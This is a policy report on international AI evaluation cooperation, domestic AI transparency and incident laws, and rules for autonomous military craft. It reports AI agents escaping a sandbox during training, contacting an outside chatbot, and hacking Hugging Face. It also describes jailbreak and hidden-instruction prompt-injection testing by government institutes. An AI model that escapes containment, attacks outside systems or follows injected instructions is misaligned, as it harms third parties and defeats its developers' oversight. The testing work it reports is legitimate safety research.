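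The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and kept that role in 2026. The membership didn't change.

The workshop's catalog came out eight months before the American–British memorandum and may have influenced it. The Commerce Department explained the memorandum more simply, as the two governments following through on what they had promised at the Bletchley summit. The workshop had also wanted companies to exchange test material, but in this case governments did.

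### Three joint exercises

| | Pilot, autumn 2024 | Second exercise, February 2025 | Third exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the main tests | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore; Britain for hacking | Singapore; Britain, Australia and the EU for hacking |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models, two of them for hacking |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, general questions | Requests a model should refuse; hacking | Fraud, leaks of private data and hacking, carried out by agents |
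| Languages | Fourteen, in one test | Ten | Nine |

The American, British and Singaporean teams met every week during the pilot. They tested Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public tests that were probably too easy for it, because they mainly wanted to learn how to work together. One problem, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, was that teams got different scores for the same model on the same questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the American team scored 96.4% and the Singaporean team 89.9%.

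To find the cause, the teams exchanged their code and the model's complete answers and read them together. They traced the gap to the settings for how the scoring program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write. A model can solve a problem and still lose the mark if it reaches the length limit before stating the answer. After the teams fixed these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

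A second gap, on a reading test called SQuAD 2.0, came from differences in prompting rather than an error. The American team got an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams kept theirs basic. Either approach is defensible, depending on whether a government wants to know what an ordinary user would get from a model or the most that a skilled user could. If governments had agreed to warn each other about any model that scored above 80, only the American result would have triggered a warning.

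The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards hold up in other languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. An AI model graded the answers, and then people from the institutes did. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and jailbreaks got past them most often. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

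The automated grader was unreliable in several languages. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Usually the model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful help, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained what the sample would need and recommended talking to a lawyer. The automated grader marked this acceptable, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

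People disagreed too, partly because laws differ. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright in Canada expired in 2016. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, which would make the prompts more realistic but the results harder to compare across countries.

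The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. An agent might have to read a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on 156 tasks in each language. One passed 46% of them on average and the other 23%.

A government couldn't tell from those scores alone whether an agent was unsafe or just unskilled. To pass, an agent had to refuse harmful tasks and also finish harmless ones, so it could fail simply because it couldn't operate the tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks for this kind of reason. Canada's team found the opposite problem in Farsi, where agents often left harmful tasks half done because they lacked the skill to finish them. The team expects agents to become less safe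 in Farsi as they become more capable.

For the hacking part, the institutes used two public puzzle sets, Cybench and Intercode. Britain, Australia and the EU began from the same settings and then changed one at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely helped. The choice of puzzle set affected the success rate more than anything else they varied. Some failures may have been the testers' fault, since a keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

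Even the write-up gives contradictory results for two models. In the detailed analysis, Model E's success rate falls as the testers raise its temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, while Model F's hardly changes. The summary of findings reverses these results. The detailed analysis is probably right, since it includes a separate measurement in which Model E's average score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. A foreign official who read only the summary would set up the next test of both models wrongly.

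This is useful groundwork, but it does not deal closely with the dangers that led governments to set up the institutes. The exercises relied largely on public tests, and anyone could download most of the models. No exercise tested whether models could help with biological or chemical weapons. American export rules had already limited what companies at the 2023 workshop could share on that subject.

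### What the institutes publish and what they keep private

The institutes publish much of their testing material online, where anyone could download it, including a laboratory in Beijing. Singapore put the prompts from the second exercise online with Moonshot, its testing software. Britain's testing software, Inspect, and the American code for running Cybench are also free to use.

In the best public example of private sharing, France gave Britain a set of hacking tasks it had built for its own use. Britain ran Mistral Large on them in the second exercise, with 13,000 prompts and ten attempts at each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the exchange but gives no scores. France had to trust Britain with an unpublished test, which is more useful when AI developers can't train their models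 on it.

In early 2026 the members still hadn't settled what evaluators should share. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists this as unresolved. Members did agree that an evaluation needs a clear purpose and that, in principle, others should be able to repeat it. But people who can repeat a test may also learn from it how to get dangerous help from a model.

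By July, when the network met in Seoul, Canada's institute had proposed being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It would still withhold jailbreak techniques and datasets on cyber attacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. If the other members follow this advice, outsiders will be able to see how the institutes test for these hazards, but not the test questions.

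The network also finished its first guide that month, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for independent evaluators and covers the choice of tests, the settings that make results comparable, ways to get the best performance out of a model, and record-keeping. Such a guide could prevent problems like the pilot's two scoring gaps. The members next plan to agree on further guidance, particularly for agents.

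Testing unreleased models is the institutes' most sensitive work. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of two leading models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It is unclear whether they ran joint pre-release tests in 2025 or 2026.

In May 2026, the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Companies often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. The announcement mentions evaluators from across the US government but no foreign partner. CAISI could still be cooperating privately with Britain, which may be the more likely arrangement for this kind of work.

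### The turn towards national security

Both governments changed their institutes' purpose in 2025. In February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* links the new name to a sharper focus on national security. In June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed the newly renamed CAISI to help industry develop voluntary standards and to improve the security of AI systems.

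The American role in the joint exercises shrank over the same period. The United States helped lead the pilot and contributed analysis to the second exercise. It was not one of the nine participants in the third, although the testers used its code for Cybench. But CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, so the United States hasn't left the network. It still seems interested in setting the methods, but less interested in joint experiments than before.

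The US government has stayed in the network. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The 2024 mission statement had presented the network as a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety.

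National security testing also involves secrecy. CAISI's agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings, and government evaluators give feedback through a group of security experts from several US agencies. In August 2026 the White House announced it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House published neither the framework nor the measures it would use. An ally therefore couldn't match its own tests to the American ones using public information.

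The move to classified work may have changed who receives information more than how much the institutes share. The United States has long-standing arrangements for exchanging secret intelligence with Britain, Canada and Australia, and could share a finding about biological weapons through those. Kenya has no such arrangement, though it wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the third exercise and provided the Kiswahili speakers. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by the think tank IAPS, discusses a tiered network. The network lists all ten members as equals, but classified work makes an informal inner circle more likely.

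### China's counterpart

When the network first met, China had no obvious body to send. It presented one, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets this as an attempt to join international discussions after the network had left China out.

CnAISDA is structured differently from most of its counterparts. Tsinghua University, one of its founders, describes it as a network that leading universities, research institutes and think tanks set up. Members include Peking University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This gives it plenty of expertise but makes it hard to know whether its experts can speak for the Chinese government. The Carnegie Endowment calls it China's "self-described"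 counterpart to the foreign institutes.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which attracted more foreign visitors than before, as a chance for CnAISDA to engage with foreign counterparts. But China wasn't on the network's membership lists from December 2025 or July 2026, and none of the reports on the three exercises names a Chinese participant. The network still tested models in Mandarin, and in the second exercise Australia ran a separate check of the Mandarin results.

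China may also be losing interest in CnAISDA as its main representative. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new international organisation led by China will take over that role, though this is one commentator's forecast. If it comes true, the two sides would no longer have matching technical bodies, and British or American testers would be less sure whom to contact.

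### Does testing with allies build confidence?

Strictly defined, confidence-building measures reduce the fear of attack between states. Canada never feared an AI attack from Singapore, for example, so by that definition the network's exercises are scientific cooperation and don't belong in this record.

The argument for including these joint tests is that they develop methods rivals could use later. In the pilot, three friendly governments tested the same public model and at first got scores more than six points apart. They could resolve the difference because each team was willing to show the others its code. If American and Chinese testers had found the same gap, each might have suspected the other of hiding what the model could do. Agreeing on a method in advance would remove the innocent causes of such a gap, so any remaining difference would be more informative.

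Governments that use common methods also don't have to hand over their models. Each could run the same test at home and give the other the score, the settings and a sample of the answers. Neither could be sure that the other had reported its score honestly, but if both had published their models, each could repeat the other's test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he wanted to exchange testing practices with China, and the network's guide would give American officials practices to share.

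The opposing argument is that a network without China divides countries more firmly into two camps, each with its own standards. Participants at UNIDIR's workshop had the same worry about small groups. The US government has made it easier for China to reject the network's standards by saying that the US takes part to counter authoritarian influence. A Chinese official could reasonably take that to mean China's influence, and then treat even a sensible rule about length limits as an American rule.

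Governments can also use tests to compete. In a May 2026 announcement, CAISI listed a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its agreements with companies. In September 2025 it had published an evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be accurate, but a government has little reason to help improve the tests if it expects them to be used this way against its own companies' models.

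Both arguments seem partly right, because they apply to different parts of an evaluation. Rules about recording settings or reporting uncertainty are politically harmless, and Chinese researchers could adopt them without asking permission. Rules about which answers are acceptable are much harder to share. The network's graders couldn't always agree on whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and American and Chinese officials would disagree about much more.

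The evidence so far favors the camps argument. The network has existed for two years, and its published methods have not led to a known joint test with China. Repeating the 2024 pilot with a Chinese team would be an inexpensive way to find out whether they could. It would need one downloadable model, a set of school maths problems and a few weeks of calls, and no one would have to reveal a secret. If the two governments couldn't manage that, they would be very unlikely to exchange tests for biological weapons.

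The exercises may also give allies a little more confidence, though more about companies than about each other. An Australian team helped run the third exercise, in which testers read records of agents at work. That kind of experience could help the Australian government check OpenAI's account of the Medicare intrusion.

### Grades for allies and for rivals

| Item | Among allies and partners | Between the United States and China |
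|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluations | Used, from November 2024 | Discussed, in November 2026 |
| Shared datasets | Used, from February 2025 | Not taken up |
| Joint red teaming | Used, by February 2025 | Not taken up |

Shared evaluations have the firmest grade among allies. By exchanging code in the pilot, the institutes found an error and corrected a score, which is the purpose of such an exchange. The US–China grade of "discussed" is based only on Bessent's remarks and would rise to "stated" if China confirmed the plan.

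The label "used" for **shared datasets** refers to the translated prompts and France's hacking tasks. Allies may also exchange data on biological or chemical dangers, but no public evidence confirms this or rules it out. Anyone in China can download the published prompts, but that doesn't count as an exchange between governments.

The grade for **joint red teaming** among allies is based partly on the second exercise, which included 251 jailbreak prompts in each full language set. This was a modest form of joint red teaming, because the institutes took the attacks from an existing collection rather than developing new ones together. The pre-release tests of 2024 were closer to what the workshop had proposed.

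The list of thirteen measures combines evaluations and datasets into one item, graded "used" among allies and "discussed" between the United States and China.

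## Measures that became domestic rules instead

The allied institutes exchanged their tests with other governments, but on three other proposals from the 2023 workshop (system cards, labels on AI-generated content and incident sharing), governments have mostly regulated companies at home and promised other states very little. Shoker and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that some of their suggestions were already being developed as consumer protections and that most of the remaining work was to persuade companies and governments that these would also help international security. Three years later, many of the consumer protections exist, but there has been little progress in making the case for their security benefits.

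| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks of companies | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Technical documentation; risk assessments and incident reports for the most capable models; machine-readable marks on generated content | Mostly the European AI Office |
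| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A transparency report for each new frontier model; incident reports | The public for the first, a state emergency office for the second |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The public and a state office |
| China's labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden metadata on generated content | Anyone who sees or inspects the file |
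| G7 reporting framework | Voluntary, open since February 2025 | Answers to a common questionnaire on risks, security, incidents and provenance | The public, on an OECD website |

The G7 framework comes closest to a measure between states. The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, the OECD turned it into a questionnaire, and about twenty organisations answered in the first round. But answering is voluntary, and nobody checks the answers. The framework does not require governments to describe their own systems, and China is not a G7 member.

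### System cards as a legal duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires AI developers to publish information that some already disclosed voluntarily in system cards. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers must publish such a model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use and some basic facts by the time they release it. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing all this satisfies the law, so companies that already published good cards had little to change.

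New York's law is similar to California's, and amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 brought it closer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules.

Outsiders such as foreign ministries would learn less from the EU's approach than from California's law, although the European regulator probably knows more than California's does. Under the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, a developer of a highly capable model gives the AI Office a detailed report on it. The developer publishes only a summary, and only where that helps to deal with serious risks.

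### What a rival can learn from a card

Suppose an American company releases a model that is very good at finding software flaws and publishes a card for it that meets California's requirements. A Chinese official has to judge whether the model endangers Chinese banks.

| What the official wants to know | What the card offers | What the official can't check | What a commitment between states could add |
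|---|---|---|---|
| How well can the model break into networks? | A summary of tests and results | Whether the testers got the most out of it | One agreed test, with settings and sample answers exchanged |
| What did the company leave out? | A note on the kind of redaction and the reason for it | The missing text | A right to ask, and a deadline for the reply |
| Does the company have a stronger model that it hasn't released? | Nothing, because the duty starts at release | Whether such a model exists | Notice when an unreleased model passes an agreed threshold |
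| Do American forces use the model? | General uses and restrictions | Military versions and how officers use them | A separate card for military systems |
| Will the next model have a card? | Only the fact that current law requires one | What legislators will do | Advance notice before the practice stops |

The workshop identified the weakness in the first row. A card often describes a base model, while the company sells a version with added safeguards. If the Chinese official tests the public version and it refuses to attack anything, the result neither confirms nor refutes the card. A rival may also misstate what its base model can do, which is partly why Shoker and colleagues recommend backing cards with joint red teaming, which the United States and China haven't tried.

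California's law deals with part of this problem. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The ban also doesn't cover withholding information, and developers may redact whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security. A detail that would worry Beijing is quite likely to fall under one of these exceptions.

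The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity. This exclusion makes sense in a state law about companies, but a rival government worries most about what the US government might do with a model.

Sources disagree about how well SB 53 provides for checking what companies disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026; lead writer Scott Singer), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the law trusts companies to disclose and empowers government bodies to check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation 2025) counters that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports the critics, since it doesn't require an audit. Illinois has gone further with a law that, according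 to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), is the first in the US to require third-party safety auditors. An audit could also somewhat reassure foreign readers if they believed the auditor was independent of the US government.

China has no close equivalent of these public reports. Developers must file security assessments with the regulator before they offer a generative service to the public, but the assessments are not published. However, several leading Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so American testers can examine them directly. A rival that can run its own tests learns more this way than it would from an excellent model card for a closed model, even if the downloadable model's own card is poor.

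### Labels on generated content

China has the most detailed labelling rules. A service that generates text, images, audio or video must add a noticeable label and put the provider's name or code in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for this metadata and warn users about content that is or may be AI-generated. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks from August 2026, with a short grace period for systems already on the market. It also generally requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are AI-generated. California's AI Transparency Act, which was due to apply from the same month, also requires large providers to offer a free tool for detecting content made by their own systems, which foreign officials could use without asking anyone.

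Labels are least useful against deliberate deception, the main concern between states. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. Someone making such a video now can use software that adds no mark, or strip the metadata before posting it, so a missing label is almost no evidence that a video is real. A label is better evidence that a video is fake, but Shoker and colleagues warn that people can also add watermarks to authentic material. During a crisis, someone could do this to make a real order look like a forgery.

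The workshop's more promising idea was for governments to mark their own AI-generated material. Any state could start this alone, without waiting for every developer to cooperate. In October 2023, US President Biden's executive order on AI called for guidance on labelling and authenticating official digital content. The stated aim was public confidence, not reassurance for foreign governments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No government appears to have promised another that it will mark its own AI-generated material. One reason, Shoker and colleagues suggest, is that states like tools whose use is hard to trace back to them.

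### Why warnings start with company reports

Governments can use the US–China incident channel to report only the incidents they know about, so domestic reporting laws determine most of what either side could send.

In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, gives New York's limit as 72 hours. The EU's code of practice has several deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

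The attack on Hugging Face shows how differently these rules work. OpenAI found out on 20 July 2026 that its agents were probably responsible, so the time limit would have started that day.

| Rule | Did it cover the attack? | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | No, according to the state | 4 August, if it had |
| New York | Not yet in force | 23 July, if it had applied |
| EU code of practice | Yes, on one lawyer's reading of the AI Act | 25 July |

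California told Pho that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), probably because of how the law defines a reportable incident. Most categories in the definition require death, injury or a catastrophe, which is defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. This threshold makes sense for a law meant to cover disasters, but it is far too high for a warning system.

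Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the attack was reportable under European law but that future ones may not be. Even so, the AI Act can require an American company to report on its own model to a foreign authority because the company sells in that authority's market. No diplomatic agreement on AI has done this. EU authorities could in principle learn of an incident from OpenAI before the US government does.

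California's emergency office may pass an incident report to the federal government but doesn't have to, and the law doesn't mention foreign governments. Officials must also consider trade secrets and national security before they send a report on. The report gives only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. IRMI, a publisher of insurance guides, lists the same four items for New York. A foreign government would need more than that to find and stop an AI agent in its own network.

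Companies may also report less than they know. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. As far as anyone has shown, most of these weren't successful attacks on outsiders, and no court has tested the claims. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If that is right, other companies may have unreported incidents too.

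According to the complaint, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, although the run continued for two more hours. In July, most of the delay came before the company knew of its own role. But when a company knows within minutes, a 15-day limit becomes the main source of delay, which a better rule could shorten.

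OpenAI has asked California to widen the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That requirement would cover the Hugging Face attack almost exactly, and it is close to the trigger that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expected for the US–China channel.

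### Do domestic rules count as adoption?

One argument for counting these rules as confidence-building measures is that the information they produce is public. Chinese officials can read an American card the day it appears, with no negotiation, and American officials can inspect the metadata in a Chinese image. Domestic rules also carry penalties, which summit declarations don't. A card's main readers are customers and regulators, so a company that lied in it to mislead Beijing would mislead them too and could be fined. A government can bluff more easily in a statement written only for its rival.

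The argument against treating domestic rules as confidence-building measures is that no state owes the information to another. If a card is vague, a foreign government has no right to a better one, and if a company stops publishing, only its home state can object. Legislators can also change the rules without telling anyone abroad. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

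Congress could override the state laws too, and SB 53 explicitly gives federal law precedence where the two conflict. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This version would also expand incident reporting, but the bill's Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). As of 2 December the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

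The risk of repeal seems a fairly weak objection to counting domestic rules, because promises between governments have lapsed too. The AI talks that Biden and Xi agreed to at Woodside stopped after one meeting, whereas repealing SB 53 would take a public vote. The rules' limited coverage is a more serious problem. They govern what companies sell, and the EU's AI Act explicitly excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems confidence-building is supposed to reassure states about. Domestic rules are therefore best counted as adoption of the documents the workshop wanted, though they do not yet serve the purpose it wanted them for.

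### Grades for cards and labels

| Measure | As a duty at home | Among the G7 | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and system cards | Set up, from August 2025 | Set up, from 2025 | Not taken up |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Set up, from September 2025 | Stated, from October 2023 | Not taken up |

In the list of thirteen measures, cards and labels are both graded "set up" because of domestic rules. The G7 grade for cards is generous, because it rests on voluntary answers from companies. Neither measure is graded "used", because there is no known case of a card or label settling one government's doubts about another. Domestic reporting laws don't change the grade for incident sharing, which remains "stated" until a government passes on a report.

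## Proposals that found no takers

A government could require system cards and labels on its own, but three of the thirteen measures need a foreign partner: rules for encounters between autonomous ships and aircraft, table-top exercises between rivals, and observation and verification of AI development. There is no public sign that any two rival governments have adopted one of these three, although most of the ideas behind them need little or no new technology.

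### Rules for encounters

Horowitz and Scharre (CNAS, 2021) argue that the best rules for an autonomous incidents agreement are ones a state would hurt itself by breaking. For example, an army that kills soldiers who try to surrender will soon face enemies who fight to the end. Similarly, a navy whose drones ignore rules for safe steering will lose drones.

Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine officer, developed an earlier proposal further in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). He distinguishes between what a rival could check from outside and what it couldn't.

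| Easier to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Whether a person or software is in control |
| Conduct in routine encounters | When the craft will fire in an emergency |
| Markings and lights | Which state owns the craft |
| Broadcasts of identity and position, compared with radar | How many craft are in the area |
| Weapons, on some craft | Whether the craft carries a nuclear weapon |

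A captain cannot check who controls an approaching drone or when it will fire, the two things he would most like to know. The promise to fire only if fired on first therefore rests on trust until somebody shoots. The rules about steering and signalling are much stronger, because every ordinary encounter would show whether they were being followed.

Shugart suggests three ways to proceed. The United States could declare that it will apply the existing rules to its uncrewed craft, it could agree with China on small additions to those rules, or the two could negotiate a fuller agreement. That agreement would include shared radio frequencies, a ban on blinding a drone's navigation sensors and a ban on uncrewed craft carrying nuclear weapons. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also means a navy could drop the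 rules when they were needed.

The existing rules are a 2014 memorandum between the American and Chinese defence ministries, its 2015 supplement on aircraft, and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which Pacific navies adopted in 2014. CUES contains safety procedures, basic communications plans and manoeuvring instructions, according to Marshall (2014) in *Pacific Naval Leaders Agree to Adopt Sea Guidelines*. Shugart (2024) argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the definitions in both the memorandum and CUES leave out uncrewed warships. CUES does mention uncrewed aircraft.

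The two governments had extended these rules before. They announced the memorandum in November 2014 without detailed provisions for aircraft, and their officials signed the supplement that added them ten months later, on 15 and 18 September 2015, according to Tordesillas.

Pacific navies came close to doing the same for drones in 2024. In January, a preparatory meeting for the Western Pacific Naval Symposium discussed a working group to prevent drone collisions at sea, according to Chinese state media cited by gCaptain. The full symposium met in Qingdao from 21 to 23 April, with an American delegation. Wang reports in *South China Sea* that members passed an updated CUES. It is unclear whether the update covers uncrewed vessels. On 1 May, Shugart still described CUES as excluding them, but his CNAS report relies on the 2014 version.

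Outside government, Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study the incidents agreement, and a workshop with people from AI companies, governments and militaries. One participant thought the group had spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone combined had spent on it before. The remark suggests that few people had worked out the details, though Founders Pledge funded the work and may have an interest in repeating it.

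### An uncrewed vessel approaches a destroyer

Suppose an American uncrewed vessel loses its satellite link while patrolling the South China Sea. A Chinese destroyer is 12 nautical miles away, almost dead ahead, and the ships are approaching each other at 15 knots each, so they will meet in 24 minutes. The middle column below combines Horowitz and Scharre's proposal with Shugart's additions.

| Moment | Under the proposed rules | Today |
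|---|---|---|
| Before the patrol | Washington tells Beijing that it is sending uncrewed vessels to the area | No duty to say so |
| First sight | Lights or a radio signal show that the vessel is uncrewed | Ordinary navigation lights, and an identity broadcast if the vessel sends one |
| The destroyer calls | An operator answers on an agreed frequency, if the link works | Standard channels, which the vessel may not be equipped to use |
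| The link is down | The vessel signals that its owner has lost control | A signal for ships that can't manoeuvre, but none for a ship that can manoeuvre and takes no orders |
| The ships get close | Both follow the collision regulations, adapted for uncrewed vessels | The same regulations, written for ships with a master aboard |
| The destroyer reacts | It leaves the vessel's sensors and control link alone, and neither side fires first | A rule against shining lasers at people, but no rule about blinding sensors |
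| Afterwards | The navies discuss the incident through a military channel | An existing working group could do this |

The collision regulations tell two ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard. If the vessel's software works, it turns even without its satellite link, and the ships pass without incident. If it doesn't turn, the Chinese captain has perhaps 15 minutes to judge why it isn't turning or responding. He can steer away, but he may also suspect an attack, because Ukrainian boats packed with explosives sank Russian warships in 2024.

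A lost-control signal would indicate to the destroyer's commander that the silence was a fault, but an attacker could send the same signal. Advance notice would be somewhat better evidence that no attack was intended, because it lets the destroyer keep its distance, which an attacker wouldn't want.

A similar incident happened in December 2016, when a Chinese naval ship picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines, close to the survey ship operating it. China said it had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships, and it returned the glider five days later. Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side was to board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but it wasn't clear that this protected a glider.

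Clearer wording wouldn't help much against deliberate harassment. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then hit it. Shugart thinks this would have broken the American–Russian agreement on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had been crewed. But he concedes in his CNAS report that such measures probably wouldn't have prevented the collision, because a state can break a rule if it wants to.

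Shugart also objects that uncrewed craft may calm a crisis, because governments can lose them without losing lives. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a strike on Iran, saying it would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If both sides prefer to confront each other with drones, they may set the rules aside in a serious crisis. The rules would then be most useful in peacetime, when they could stop an accident from starting a crisis.

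### Markings and off-limits areas

A marking would have to show how autonomous a drone is, because observers can't see its software the way they can see a fighter's missiles when the pilot tips a wing. Apart from the risk of false markings, CNAS points out that "levels of autonomy" are hard to define, especially for a craft that can switch between modes. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems. A foreign captain would know even less, and if he trusted a marking but misread it, that could be more dangerous than having no marking.

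A mark that meant only "nobody aboard" would avoid most of these problems. The captain would learn less from it, but he would know that no crew was refusing to reply and that a collision would kill nobody on the other ship.

Off-limits areas could include demilitarised zones, airliner routes and waters that several states claim. A government may fear that keeping its drones out of disputed waters will look like giving up its claim. Shugart proposes agreeing on types of area instead of specific places, and banning only armed uncrewed craft from them. In a crisis, either side could then announce where the restriction applied. This avoids having to agree on a map beforehand, but it leaves the decision until the two sides trust each other least. Small drones are also hard to detect, so neither side could be sure that an area was clear of them.

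### Exercises and unofficial talks

The organiser of a table-top exercise for American and Chinese officials might start with a scenario in which an AI agent has disrupted a Chinese port's computers, and ask each team what it would do. After an hour, the organiser could reveal that the agent came from an American company, and later that copies of the agent were still running.

In a joint exercise, each government would see whom the other calls, how long it takes to decide and what evidence it would believe. If the American team sent its warning through the Treasury while the Chinese team waited for a call from the Pentagon, they would find a serious fault in the new incident channel without a real incident. Shoker and colleagues also expected exercises to show governments weaknesses in their own procedures.

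Officials may behave more calmly in a simulation than in a crisis, or hide how their government makes decisions. Shoker and colleagues also warn that even simulations can be hard to organise when trust is low. They suggest that competitors could hold exercises at unofficial meetings, or that international bodies could host them.

The nearest examples are research, domestic training and a promise:

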